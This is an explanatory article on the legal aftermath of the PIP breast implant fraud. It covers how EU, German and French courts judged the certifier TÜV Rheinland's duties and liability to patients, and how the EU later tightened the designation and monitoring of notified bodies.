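An advocate general may give the judges an independent, non-binding opinion before they decide such a case. Sharpston (2016), in *Conclusions de l’avocat général Mme Eleanor Sharpston*, started from the expertise that the Directive required of notified bodies. She thought that experts needed some discretion in how they worked, that their role was to apply science rather than enforce the law, and that the Directive aimed at a high level of protection, not an absolute one.

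TÜV Rheinland had stressed the cooperative side of its relationship with PIP. Sharpston found this too simple, because the Directive also required the notified body to be independent and gave it powers of investigation. But she accepted that a notified body may normally presume that a manufacturer follows its approved quality system and makes its products to the approved design. She therefore concluded that the body had no general duty to inspect devices, read business records or arrive unannounced.

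She then considered three kinds of defect: one that nobody could have foreseen, an honest mistake that a competent outsider could have spotted, and a fraud. In all three cases the notified body had to suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate once the defect was clear, unless the manufacturer put things right. It also had to watch for possible mistakes and fraud, and to act on warnings from its own inspections or any other source. It could largely choose its own measures, but a national court could still ask what a body using all due care would have done in the circumstances. The court might find that such a body would have tested an implant or read the invoices.

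On liability, TÜV Rheinland pointed to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. Sharpston replied that this law did not affect claims based on fault. The German government cited *Yonemoto*, a 2005 case in which the Court of Justice had held that a member state could not make an importer responsible for ensuring that machines from another member state met EU safety requirements. Sharpston noted that the same judgment allowed states to impose specific duties on importers, and reasoned that they could certainly do the same with notified bodies, whose role was much larger. She concluded that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients under national law.

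Ireland feared serious economic consequences and asked the Court to apply any such liability only from the date of its judgment. Sharpston agreed, except where a body's insurance already covered the liability. Palmer and Campbell (2017), barristers whose colleagues represented various parties in the PIP litigation, pointed out in *Defective medical devices* that this exception could have had a perverse result. Because insurance was compulsory, a body that had broken the law by going uninsured could have escaped liability, while one that had complied might have had to pay.

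### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice ruled on 16 February 2017 and largely followed Sharpston on the notified body's duties. It held that Annex II required the initial inspection and periodic assessments, but did not generally require the body to make unannounced inspections or examine devices or business records.

The Court rejected several parties' argument that these measures were optional. It relied on Article 16(6), which required a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the problem. It reasoned that this obligation would be a "dead letter" if a body were free to do nothing when it had evidence of a possible breach. It therefore found that notified bodies had a general duty to act with all due diligence and a duty to be alert. Once there is evidence that a device may not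 comply, the body must take all necessary steps to establish whether the manufacturer can keep its certificate.

The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of devices. It relied on the Directive's preamble, which calls for a high level of protection for patients, and on an earlier ruling that the Directive is meant to protect people's safety as well as their health in the strict sense. This removed the main ground on which the Zweibrücken court had dismissed Schmitt's appeal.

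But the Court did not give patients a right to damages under EU law. It cited *Paul*, a 2004 case in which bank depositors had sued the German state over poor banking supervision. The Court held in that case that a directive can impose supervisory duties and aim to protect people without giving them a right to compensation. The Medical Devices Directive contained no rule on the liability of notified bodies, and its requirement that they carry liability insurance was too vague to create one.

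National law therefore decides when a notified body must compensate patients, subject to two general principles of EU law. A state may not treat claims based on EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims (the principle of equivalence), or make claims based on EU law practically impossible or excessively difficult to pursue (the principle of effectiveness).

### How a certifier that does not look finds evidence

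The weakness in this reasoning is that a notified body has to make unannounced visits, test products or check invoices only if it already has evidence against a manufacturer, and these steps are among the most likely sources of such evidence when the manufacturer is dishonest. Palmer and Campbell called the Court's position "somewhat circular", because the notified body itself judges which steps are necessary. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen asked how TÜV Rheinland could have learned of the fraud other than from public sources. They thought it very unlikely that announced inspections alone would uncover a fraud like PIP's, and noted that certification depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

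The rule is not completely circular, because due diligence also applies to the work a notified body has to do anyway. An auditor at an ordinary announced visit can ask for the manufacturer's complaint records, and PIP's would have shown the steep rise in ruptures. The threshold is also low, since the evidence need only indicate that a device *may* not comply. On a demanding reading of the rule, TÜV Rheinland could have found grounds for suspicion without a surprise visit. A court might still have excused it for missing them, because Afssaps had seen the same figures and attributed them to over-reporting.

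The Court did not say whether a notified body must act only on what it knows or also on what it should have found out. Palmer and Campbell listed this among the points left to national courts. If only actual knowledge counts, a certifier takes on more duties by looking harder, and a manufacturer that hides its fraud well reduces its certifier's duties. Sharpston's presumption that manufacturers comply is sensible for honest companies, but it has the same drawback because dishonest ones benefit from it most.

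In the Court's defence, Annex II provides that a notified body "may" make unannounced visits. Reading this as "must" would have rewritten the law and imposed the new duty retrospectively. The EU later wrote the checks that Schmitt had demanded into the Medical Device Regulation. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen remark that this could be taken as implicit confirmation that the Directive had not required them. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures also spell out duties to settle disputes about existing law.

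It is also uncertain whether checking the invoices would have exposed PIP. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the company kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices to show the expected purchases of medical gel. If the forgeries were convincing, a duty to examine business records would have achieved little by itself. PIP would have found it harder to deceive a notified body that had to test the implants.

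### The dispute over who should pay

Scholars also criticised the Court for separating the duty to protect patients from any right of patients to claim compensation. Norbert Reich, whom Verbruggen and van Leeuwen cite, had argued before the judgment that *Paul* should not apply to notified bodies. He considered that case specific to banking supervision, where the legislation aimed to create a single licence for banks and liability would have worked against that aim. The Medical Devices Directive, by contrast, named patient protection as one of its objectives. Sharpston had also found the two sets of rules too different for a useful comparison.

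Verbruggen and van Leeuwen add that in *Schmitt* the Court took only the first of the two steps it had taken in *Paul*. In *Paul* it had looked for an express right to compensation and then asked whether the legislation needed common liability rules to work. They also find it inconsistent that the Court invoked equivalence and effectiveness, which normally protect rights under EU law, after holding that EU law gave patients no right to compensation. They suggest the judges may have known that their finding on the purpose of notified bodies would be enough for the German court to resolve the question under its own law.

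In its *Case Analysis* (2017), the law firm Bristows called the ruling a missed opportunity to define what notified bodies must do, and warned that some PIP patients might receive compensation while others in the same position received none. It also noted that the new Medical Device Regulation did not close the gap, because it requires insurance but does not make notified bodies liable to patients.

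There are arguments for restraint, however. Palmer and Campbell suggested that French and German courts may have been reluctant to impose liability because the system relies on companies like TÜV Rheinland continuing to do the work. The legal scholar Harm Schepel had raised a related concern about *Fra.bo*, a 2012 judgment in which the Court applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private German certifier. He thought it was more likely to paralyse European standard-setting than to strengthen its integrity. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen see *Schmitt* as a further step towards making private bodies that control access to the market answer to public law. They acknowledge that private certification may lose its appeal if it becomes too much like public regulation, but welcome the development because it helps those affected defend their interests in court.

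### Why Schmitt lost in 2017

The case then returned to Germany and ended on 22 June 2017, when the Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Schmitt's appeal (*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie*, 2017). The judges found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached any duty. It had audited PIP regularly, and PIP had switched its production process before each inspection and shown the auditors only documents for the approved gel. Without a breach, neither route to compensation could succeed, so the judges did not decide whether either was open to patients.

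Schmitt's lawyers argued that TÜV Rheinland had had enough warning before December 2008, when she received her implants. The court rejected each of their examples:

| Alleged warning | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| A 2001 warning by the US regulator, the FDA | It concerned saline implants, and TÜV Rheinland learned of it only in 2011 |
| A British regulators' report of December 2000 | It dealt with soya oil as a filling, not with PIP's reliability |
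| A special French form for reporting breast implant incidents, used from 2002 | The lawyers raised this too late |
| The risk class of the implants, and how easily a manufacturer could swap the silicone unnoticed | This was an abstract danger, not evidence about PIP |

In June 2017 Schmitt's lawyers argued that the FDA had published its warning on its website in 2001, where TÜV Rheinland could easily have read it. This might have forced the court to decide whether a notified body must act on information it should have found. But a final appeal in Germany concerns only the law, so the judges refused to consider the new fact. They also refused to consider the French reporting form, because Schmitt had given the lower courts the French report describing it without explaining what in the report supported her case.

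The FDA warning might not have saved her claim. According to the German court, the warning concerned saline implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write instead that the FDA found in 2000 that PIP was using industrial silicone, which would have been powerful evidence, but the court's account fits better with what PIP was selling in the United States at the time.

The parties also gave the court an incomplete list of audits. They agreed on eight visits, the last in March 2006, but the French authorities also recorded renewal audits in July 2002 and September 2007. The parties' list includes a February 2001 visit that is not on the French list. The court did not discuss the September 2007 audit in its judgment, although it was the longest that TÜV Rheinland carried out at PIP and the last before Schmitt's operation. It took place in the year when PIP's reported ruptures more than tripled.

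The Bundesgerichtshof held that Schmitt had not established, on the facts properly before the court, that TÜV Rheinland had any reason to investigate before December 2008. It made no finding about the warnings of 2009. But its rejection of the "abstract danger" argument was a point of law and applied more widely. Even for the riskiest devices, a notified body had to go beyond its ordinary checks only if there was some sign of trouble with the particular product.

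### The protective statute ruling of 2020

A public health insurer brought the case that settled whether patients could use either route. It had paid for operations on 26 women with PIP implants and wanted TÜV Rheinland to reimburse €50,287.15, or about €1,900 per woman. It also asked for a declaration covering future costs, including costs for insured women it did not yet know about. Under German law the women's claims passed to the insurer, so it had to show that TÜV Rheinland was liable to the women.

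The courts in Nuremberg dismissed the claim. The higher regional court ruled in June 2018 that TÜV Rheinland could not be liable to patients on any legal basis, so it did not examine how the company had carried out its work. On 27 February 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof overturned that decision.

The court agreed that the contract did not protect patients. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland to gain access to the market, and a manufacturer's general wish that its products should harm nobody did not make the agreement a contract for the patients' benefit. The women also had no direct contact with the certification. Courts sometimes hold an expert liable to an outsider who relied on the expert's report, for example on the progress of a building project. But nothing suggested that the women had chosen their implants because of TÜV Rheinland's work, which they could not see. The court added that the CE marking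 is only a condition for selling the device, not a special seal of quality.

The insurer won its argument on the protective statute. The judges held that the German rules on conformity assessment, read together with Annex II, were intended to protect individual patients, and that the notified body shared this task with the manufacturer. They relied on the Court of Justice's finding about the purpose of notified bodies, on the independence that the law required of these bodies, and on the bodies' power to withdraw certificates, which resembled that of a public authority.

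The court did not think the manufacturer's insolvency alone justified making someone else pay, but it saw two other reasons for holding notified bodies liable to patients. First, in medicines regulation, where a public authority approves products, patients could at least in some circumstances claim from the state if the authority breached its duties. Exempting notified bodies would give patients less protection merely because Europe had given the task to private companies. Second, a certifier that was too strict risked a claim from its client, so without liability to patients it would have faced no comparable risk for being too lax.

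The argument that liability gives notified bodies an incentive to be careful is persuasive, but the effect is limited because they must investigate further only when they have evidence of a problem. A patient must prove a breach to win, and a notified body that carried out its routine audits and came across nothing suspicious has usually not committed one. The threat of liability therefore encourages notified bodies to do their compulsory work carefully and follow up on warnings, but gives them much less reason to look for fraud unprompted.

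The insurer's allegations fitted this narrower kind of duty better than Schmitt's had. The insurer claimed that irregularities in PIP's quality assurance had come to light in 1996 and continued until 2004, and that TÜV Rheinland had neither detected nor resolved them. It also claimed that TÜV Rheinland had failed to respond to deviations found in 2001 and again between 2004 and 2007. TÜV Rheinland disputed these claims. The Bundesgerichtshof assumed they were true only to decide the point of law, and sent the case back to Nuremberg to determine whether TÜV Rheinland had breached its duty and whether the breach had caused the damage. It also left open a claim under section 823(1), the general rule on negligent injury, but said that this rule would not automatically require more care than the Directive did.

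### The last German claim

No German claimant appears to have won a judgment for damages on the basis of the 2020 ruling. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) announced that the last pending German claim had failed after a September 2023 judgment by the Darmstadt regional court became final. The company counted more than 240 decisions in its favour by 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts. By its account, the courts found that it had fulfilled its duties and could not have detected the fraud with the means available to a private body.

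TÜV Rheinland described the German courts as unanimous "across all instances", which overstates its success. It cited the 2017 ruling but omitted the one from 2020, in which Germany's highest civil court overturned a Nuremberg court's judgment in the company's favour. The Nuremberg court had not decided whether TÜV Rheinland did its work properly, because it considered the question irrelevant. The company also did not mention how the insurer's case ended, although that case must have ended by the time the Darmstadt judgment became final.

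According to TÜV Rheinland, courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims over PIP implants. It acknowledged that France was the one exception and expected the litigation there to continue.

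## How French courts judged TÜV Rheinland

The French litigation against TÜV Rheinland began as a dispute over PIP's insurance. Allianz, which had insured PIP from 2005 to 2010, asked the commercial court in Toulon to annul the contracts because PIP had lied about its gel. Implant distributors joined the case to argue that Allianz had to pay. They also brought in two TÜV Rheinland companies, the German notified body and its French subsidiary, whose auditors had carried out or joined the visits to PIP. Many women with the implants then joined the case.

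TÜV Rheinland was much more likely than PIP to be able to pay thousands of people. PIP had been in liquidation since March 2010, and its insurance was small compared with the claims. When the Aix-en-Provence court of appeal ordered PIP's insurer, Allianz, to compensate 29 women, it limited Allianz's cover to €3 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

### The judgments of 2013 to 2015

Six distributors from Bulgaria, Brazil, Italy, Syria, Mexico and Romania claimed a total of €28 million. Nearly 1,700 women asked for €16,000 each, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). Most of them lived in South America. PIP had exported more than 80 percent of its implants, about half of them to Latin America, as AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013) reports.

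The Toulon court ruled for the claimants on 14 November 2013. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, sets out the reasoning. The judges thought that notified bodies performed a public role and, by certifying a product, guaranteed that it met a recognised standard of safety. They considered TÜV Rheinland's task easy, because the approved design named only one gel, Nusil. TÜV Rheinland had never made an unannounced visit, and the judges had no doubt that one would have uncovered stocks of another gel. TÜV Rheinland had also failed to notice that PIP bought too little Nusil gel for the number of implants it made. The court held the French subsidiary liable as well, because its auditors had inspected PIP although the subsidiary was not itself a notified body.

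The court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each woman a provisional €3,000 while experts assessed her losses. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported €3,400, perhaps because its figure included legal costs. In all, TÜV Rheinland paid €5.8 million.

TÜV Rheinland appealed, but the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence refused to suspend the Toulon judgment, so the company had to pay while its appeal was pending, as an article in Le Quotidien du Médecin explains. Some accounts almost certainly mistake this January 2014 decision for a ruling on the appeal. CMS wrote that the Aix court upheld the Toulon judgment on 1 January, a public holiday, and another article in Le Quotidien du Médecin also has the court confirming the order that month. The court decided the appeal in July 2015, in TÜV Rheinland's favour. When it found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2021, it called this the first such finding by any court of appeal.

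In September 2014 a civil court in Paris rejected one woman's claim against TÜV Rheinland because she had not proved any fault, but ordered Allianz to pay her a provisional €12,000. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland described this as the first French decision on the merits by professional judges. The judges of French commercial courts, by contrast, are elected businesspeople.

By the time the Aix court ruled on 2 July 2015, more than 3,000 people had joined the Toulon case. The court dismissed all their claims and the distributors' claims. *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* (Yeo, 2015) summarises the judgment as TÜV Rheinland described it. The court held that the certifier's job was to assess the quality system and the design from the documents PIP supplied, not to check which materials were in the product, and that it had no right to search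 the factory. The judges thought nothing TÜV Rheinland did could have revealed that PIP was substituting its own gel, because PIP had falsified its accounts and hidden all traces of the gel during audits.

The ruling meant the women had to return the money. Corbière wrote in *Accompagnement des femmes victimes de l'affaire PIP*, a parliamentary question published in May 2018, that they also owed interest and that bailiffs were taking some of it directly from their wages.

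### The Cour de cassation's decision of 2018

Other women had sued in the meantime, and on 20 January 2017 the Toulon court again found TÜV Rheinland liable, despite the reversal of its earlier judgment. It awarded a provisional €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The judges criticised TÜV Rheinland for never taking an implant from the production line for analysis, which they believed the Directive required. Four weeks later the EU Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, which made that part of the Toulon court's reasoning untenable.

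The Cour de cassation, France's highest court in civil and criminal matters, reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not decide the facts again. On 10 October 2018 it quashed the Aix judgment of 2015. According to the health ministry's answer to Corbière, it did so because the Aix judges had not considered whether TÜV Rheinland, by examining PIP's accounts as part of its surveillance, could have seen that the purchases of Nusil gel bore no relation to the number of implants sold.

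As in *Schmitt*, the court required certifiers to test implants and check purchase records only if there was evidence that a device might not comply, although *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (Hielard and Taix, 2018) gives the impression that it expected this in every case. The decision therefore did not establish that TÜV Rheinland was at fault. It sent the case to the Paris court of appeal for a new hearing and overturned the ruling that had obliged some 1,700 women to repay their compensation (Medical Xpress, 2018).

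### Three appeal courts in 2021

Within about four months in 2021, three courts of appeal applied this rule to the same audits and reached different results.

| Court of appeal | Claimants | At fault? | Period of liability | Provisional sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 14 January | More than 200 women living in Sweden | No | None | None |
| Aix-en-Provence, 11 February | 19,661 women, of whom the court admitted 13,456; a clinic and distributors | Yes | April 2001 to March 2010 | €3,000 per woman |
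| Paris, 20 May | About 2,500 women; distributors | Yes | 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010 | €3,000 or €6,000 per woman |

The Versailles judges found that TÜV Rheinland knew of nothing suggesting the implants did not comply and had "appropriately reacted to the information it received". TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) quotes the judgment to support the company's position.

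The Aix judges held that a certifier's duty of vigilance was stronger for products already suspected of posing risks, such as breast implants. They found that TÜV Rheinland had to check where the raw materials came from, in particular by examining PIP's materials accounts. They rejected the claims of 6,205 women whose documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

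The Paris judges relied on a wider range of evidence. TÜV Rheinland's own audit reports, though favourable, recorded large and recurrent deviations from the approved quality system. PIP's sterilisation process and its monitoring of incidents that harmed patients were inadequate. The auditors had also been unable to check a complaints database that PIP created in February 2006. TÜV Rheinland answered that none of the deviations was critical, none concerned the gel, and PIP had corrected each one. The judges replied that following up individual corrections did not excuse overlooking how the problems had accumulated.

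They also criticised TÜV Rheinland for not carrying out an audit in 2005. TÜV Rheinland pointed out that the Directive set no interval between audits and said that its 13 audits had been 11.5 months apart on average. The dates the French authorities recorded give an average of about 13 months.

The courts were particularly critical of the French subsidiary. Its auditors had signed all but one of the final audit reports, played down the deviations and recommended keeping the certification. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP since 1997. It managed the commercial relationship between PIP and the German notified body and set the notified body's fee. Prescrire, a French medical journal, said this confused auditing with managing the finances of certification. TÜV Rheinland objected that most of these facts dated from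 after 2006 and did not show a lack of independence.

### The missing purchases of approved gel

The most important evidence came from the criminal investigation into PIP. It showed that PIP's purchases of Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none at all in 2004. In that year PIP made about 20,000 of the silicone implants for which Nusil was the only approved filling. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) sets out how the Aix judges built their finding of fault on these figures:

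1. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department at the audits between November 2004 and February 2009. They told investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.
2. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the computerised purchasing database, but it did not falsify the entries for Nusil gel.
3. The lack of any purchases in 2004, and the mismatch between gel ordered and implants made, was an obvious anomaly. It suggested that the implants might not comply.
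4. That evidence justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have shown that PIP was using something else.

This reasoning largely avoids the circularity in *Schmitt*, where a certifier has to look harder only if it already has evidence. The French judges did not have to decide that every certifier must examine a manufacturer's purchases, because TÜV Rheinland's auditors said they had done so (step 1). The evidence was in records the auditors had already inspected.

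Step 2 matters just as much, because it conflicts with earlier descriptions of the fraud. The Aix judgment of 2015 cited falsified accounts, and legal scholars have written that PIP forged invoices to show the expected purchases of medical gel. If PIP had done that consistently, its recorded purchases would have matched its output. The later finding is more specific, since it separates the entries for industrial gel from those for Nusil gel, and the Cour de cassation did not overturn it.

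TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was much harder than the judges suggested. Its auditors worked by sampling, as the professional standards provided. They reviewed some documents, questioned some employees and followed some randomly chosen batches. To find the mismatch, they would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from Nusil, then identify the relevant implants, calculate how much gel these needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland considered this an additional measure, necessary only if there was already evidence of a problem with the gel.

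The argument has some force for a year in which purchases were low, but much less for 2004, when there were none. If an implant holds roughly 300 grams of gel, 20,000 implants need about six tonnes, so PIP would have had to start the year with an enormous stock. An auditor could have asked about that without a full materials reconciliation. Sampling might have raised the same question, since an auditor who traced a recent batch back to its gel would have looked for a delivery that did not exist.

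But the judges had the advantage of hindsight. The investigators who compiled the figures already knew that PIP had substituted the gel, while the auditors had a few days to review an entire quality system. Françoise Schlemmer, director of the notified bodies' European association, told Yeo that an audit of two or three days a year could hardly be expected to detect such a fraud. The claim that an unannounced visit would "necessarily" have exposed the fraud is also hard to prove, and TÜV Rheinland called it a bare assertion. It is plausible, though, because PIP was using industrial gel by the tonne and its staff would have had no time to move it.

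TÜV Rheinland won in Germany under the same EU rule. The warnings that Schmitt's lawyers presented to the highest civil court there did not include these purchase figures.

### When the fault began

A certifier that must investigate only if there is evidence of a problem cannot be at fault before that evidence exists. The French courts therefore had to decide when TÜV Rheinland's liability began, and which women could claim depended on that date.

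On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that both TÜV Rheinland companies had been at fault, but it quashed the Aix court's starting dates for their liability as self-contradictory. The Aix judges had made the companies liable from April 2001, although they accepted that the fraud began in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed the mismatch at their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004.

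The Paris judges had made the opposite mistake by holding that TÜV Rheinland did not have to make an unannounced visit before 1 September 2006. They had themselves found that purchases of Nusil gel were already too low before then and were zero in 2004. TÜV Rheinland had complained that the judgment did not explain why an unannounced visit became necessary on that date. The Cour de cassation held that the earlier purchase figures already justified one.

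The Paris court's cutoff date excluded every woman who had received her implants before September 2006. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, these were several hundred of the 2,500 claimants, including Colombian, Venezuelan and British women. In its 2023 decision on the Paris judgment, the Cour de cassation lifted this limit only for J&D Medicals, a Bulgarian distributor, although Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had lifted it. The women whom the Paris court had turned away because of the date could not rely on that result directly, even though the reasoning fits their cases equally well.

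The two corrections suggest that TÜV Rheinland's liability started with the audit of November 2004, but the Cour de cassation left the Lyon court of appeal to set the date. The criminal courts found that PIP had used its own gel from October 2002. If liability started in November 2004, women who received the implants in the roughly two years between those dates would have no claim against the certifier, although they were victims of the same fraud. They could argue for an earlier date, because TÜV Rheinland also audited PIP in November 2003, when purchases of Nusil gel had already fallen.

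The Cour de cassation also quashed the Versailles judgment in full, which reopened the claims of the women in Sweden. But the litigation ended for women who had failed to show that their claims were admissible. In February and April 2023, the court dismissed appeals by claimants whom the Versailles and Aix courts had rejected on that ground, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

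### Compensation without a ruptured implant

The provisional awards did not depend on whether an implant had ruptured. Women who joined the case at first instance received €3,000, plus another €3,000 if they had also claimed for a second kind of harm. Women who joined on appeal received €6,000 for both kinds of harm (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

One kind of harm was the women's anxiety after health authorities advised check-ups or removal of the implants. The other was the moral harm of learning that PIP had used an industrial gel, which the judges considered a violation of the women's right to respect for their health.

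TÜV Rheinland objected that PIP had used the undeclared gel in only part of its production, so some claimants had never been exposed to it. It also argued that each woman should have to prove her anxiety with medical or other objective evidence. The Cour de cassation rejected both arguments. It accepted that the uncertainty and the increased risk of complications were enough to establish anxiety for each woman.

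TÜV Rheinland also argued that it owed nothing to people outside the EU, because the CE marking only gives access to the European market and other countries decide for themselves which implants to allow. The judges answered that buyers elsewhere also trusted the marking. They had evidence that European certification mattered abroad, because authorities in Colombia, Brazil and Mexico issued alerts, suspended sales or advised distributors to stop selling after the French warning in 2010. The judges reasoned that if TÜV Rheinland had acted earlier, sales in those countries would have stopped earlier too.

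This holding was important because many of the claimants lived in Latin America. It also means that a notified body's liability can extend to every country where a manufacturer uses the body's certificate to sell a product.

### A victim of fraud that was also at fault

The criminal courts, by contrast, treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud. It filed a criminal complaint against PIP early on. In December 2013 the Marseille criminal court convicted Mas and four other managers of aggravated deception and fraud, as ANSM reported. It sentenced Mas to four years in prison. On 2 May 2016 the Aix court of appeal upheld the convictions, and Mas also received a fine of €75,000. The Cour de cassation made TÜV Rheinland's status as a victim final in 2018, the same year it reopened the civil claims against the company. Mas died in 2019.

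These outcomes are compatible because the courts decided different questions. To convict the managers of fraud against TÜV Rheinland, the criminal judges had to find that they had deceived it to obtain its certificates. They did not have to decide whether a more careful certifier would have seen through the deception. The civil judges did, because the claims before them rested on the general French rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it.

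Both findings can be true because of how PIP kept its books. PIP had removed the industrial gel from its purchasing database, so no check of the database would have revealed it, and in that respect TÜV Rheinland was deceived. But PIP left the records of its Nusil purchases intact, and the civil courts blamed TÜV Rheinland for missing what those records showed.

TÜV Rheinland thought it unfair to pay for someone else's crime. "The great absentee is PIP," said its lawyer Christelle Coslin after the 2023 decisions. The company also said that PIP had concealed all evidence of other materials and that its own role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. The notified bodies' association warned in 2015 that if certifiers were liable for their clients' deliberate fraud, they would need so much insurance that they might not survive.

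Olivier Aumaître, who represented thousands of the claimants, warned in 2018 that Europe's certification system would be meaningless if nobody was held responsible for the implants. Patrice Spinosi, who acted for an association of some 600 Venezuelan women, said it would not be normal if victims could not hold responsible those who had certified products put into their bodies.

The French position is more moderate than either side suggests, because the 2023 decisions hold TÜV Rheinland liable only from the point at which it should have acted on evidence available to it. A certifier that guaranteed its client's honesty would be liable from the first fraudulent implant. The financial burden is still heavy, because PIP is insolvent and TÜV Rheinland has little prospect of recovering the money from it.

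### Payments and open cases since 2023

The €3,000 awards were advances, and medical experts then had to assess each woman's losses. In early 2023 the Aix court set compensation for 13 women. The amounts ranged from €7,000 to more than €37,000, with an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The women's lawyers expected the decision to serve as a benchmark. Thousands of assessments were still under way that May, Coslin said.

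Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that in January 2024 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Great Britain. That comes to at least €16,500 each, similar to the previous large award. The court held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the mismatch between gel orders and implants from 2002 onwards. It is unclear why the other 714 claimants failed. In earlier cases, courts had rejected women who could not prove which model they had or who had received it too early. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer criticised the ruling and recommended an appeal.

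The Cour de cassation has since kept to its position. In decisions of 31 January and 5 June 2024, it held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, which could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, in *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Lyon court of appeal had ruled by December 2026 on the cases sent to it in 2023. The court had to decide the starting date, among other issues, and either side could appeal to the Cour de cassation again.

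## How notified bodies are now designated and monitored

TÜV Rheinland's certificates allowed PIP to sell its implants in every EU member state, but only Germany had designated and supervised TÜV Rheinland. The French and British authorities had no formal role in designating or supervising it.

Each member state thus depended on the others' supervision. A strict authority gained little, because manufacturers could hire a more lenient notified body abroad. When an authority was lax, some of the harm fell on patients in other countries, because the devices its notified bodies approved were used throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports signs of significant differences in how countries designated and monitored notified bodies and in how thoroughly those bodies assessed devices. The notified bodies themselves acknowledged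 these differences.

However, poor designation does not explain the PIP scandal well. TÜV Rheinland would probably have met stricter criteria too, given its reputation. The French courts that found it at fault criticised its audits, not Germany's decision to designate it. The scandal gave the EU a reason to fix weak designation, which turned out to be a clearer problem at other notified bodies.

### The 2013 regulation

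National authorities began in 2012 by rechecking the notified bodies they had designated. By the end of the year, nearly all the countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had confirmed those bodies' designations. In at least eight of these countries, the review led to corrective measures or narrowed the range of work a body could do, and one body asked to give up its designation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* then brought outsiders into the process. The European Commission could not rewrite the Medical Devices Directive on its own, so it presented the regulation as a common interpretation of the Directive's short list of criteria. The preamble attributes the differences in notified bodies' competence and strictness to technical progress and does not mention PIP.

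Under the regulation, whenever a country assessed a candidate, assessors from two other member states and a representative of the Commission had to take part, including in the visit to the candidate's premises. Within 45 days of the visit, this team had to report the failings it found and recommend whether to designate the body. Authorities in all the other countries could read the reports and raise concerns. The authority that received the application still made the decision, but had to give reasons if it did not follow the team's recommendations. The same procedure applied when a body wanted to assess new types of device or renew its designation, which now expired after five years at most.

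Applicants had to fill in a standard form and attach 42 sets of documents, on matters ranging from managers' bonuses to the procedure for withdrawing a certificate. The Commission also made the rules on independence more specific. A notified body could not assess a manufacturer if, in the previous three years, it had advised that manufacturer, a supplier or a competitor on the legal requirements for the products. It could subcontract particular tasks but not a whole audit, and it had to make the final decision itself.

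A notified body also had to ensure that its subsidiaries worked as strictly as its headquarters and did not compromise its independence. This rule is closely relevant to the PIP case because judges in Paris later criticised TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary.

After designating a notified body, the authority had to visit it, review a sample of its files and watch its auditors at work. It had to do this at least every 12 months if the body had more than 100 clients, and at least every 18 months otherwise. It also had to visit at short notice or unannounced when necessary. The Commission could investigate a notified body whose competence was in doubt, but it could only ask the member state to act on the findings.

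### What the joint assessments found

Joint assessments began before they were compulsory. The European Commission counts 25 voluntary ones between January 2013 and November 2014, in all 23 countries that had notified bodies under EU device law, including Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

By May 2014 the teams had covered 22 of the countries, and the European Commission published their first results. Every assessment had found between 5 and 20 non-conformities, or failures to meet a requirement. In about half of the countries, the body assessed had between one and six major ones. Three problems were the most common:

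- The body could not properly show that its staff were qualified.
- It did not review manufacturers' clinical evaluations thoroughly enough.
- It did not sample the technical files of medium-risk devices (classes IIa and IIb) as it should have.

All the bodies had to correct their failings to keep their designations. In serious cases the authority temporarily suspended the body or restricted its work, and sometimes all the certificates it had issued had to be reassessed. One body lost its designation completely. Several others gave up their work in 2013 before any joint assessment of them was announced. The Commission does not give their reasons, so it is unclear whether they expected to fail or no longer found the work worthwhile.

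These figures do not show what share of all notified bodies had serious failings, because the teams usually assessed only one body per country. A non-conformity can also be minor, and a team that spends days looking for problems will usually find some. But the number of major failings is hard to dismiss, because most national authorities had rechecked and confirmed their high-risk bodies only about a year earlier. The teams also found weaknesses in some of the authorities, and at least one member state quickly improved its authority's capacity and competence.

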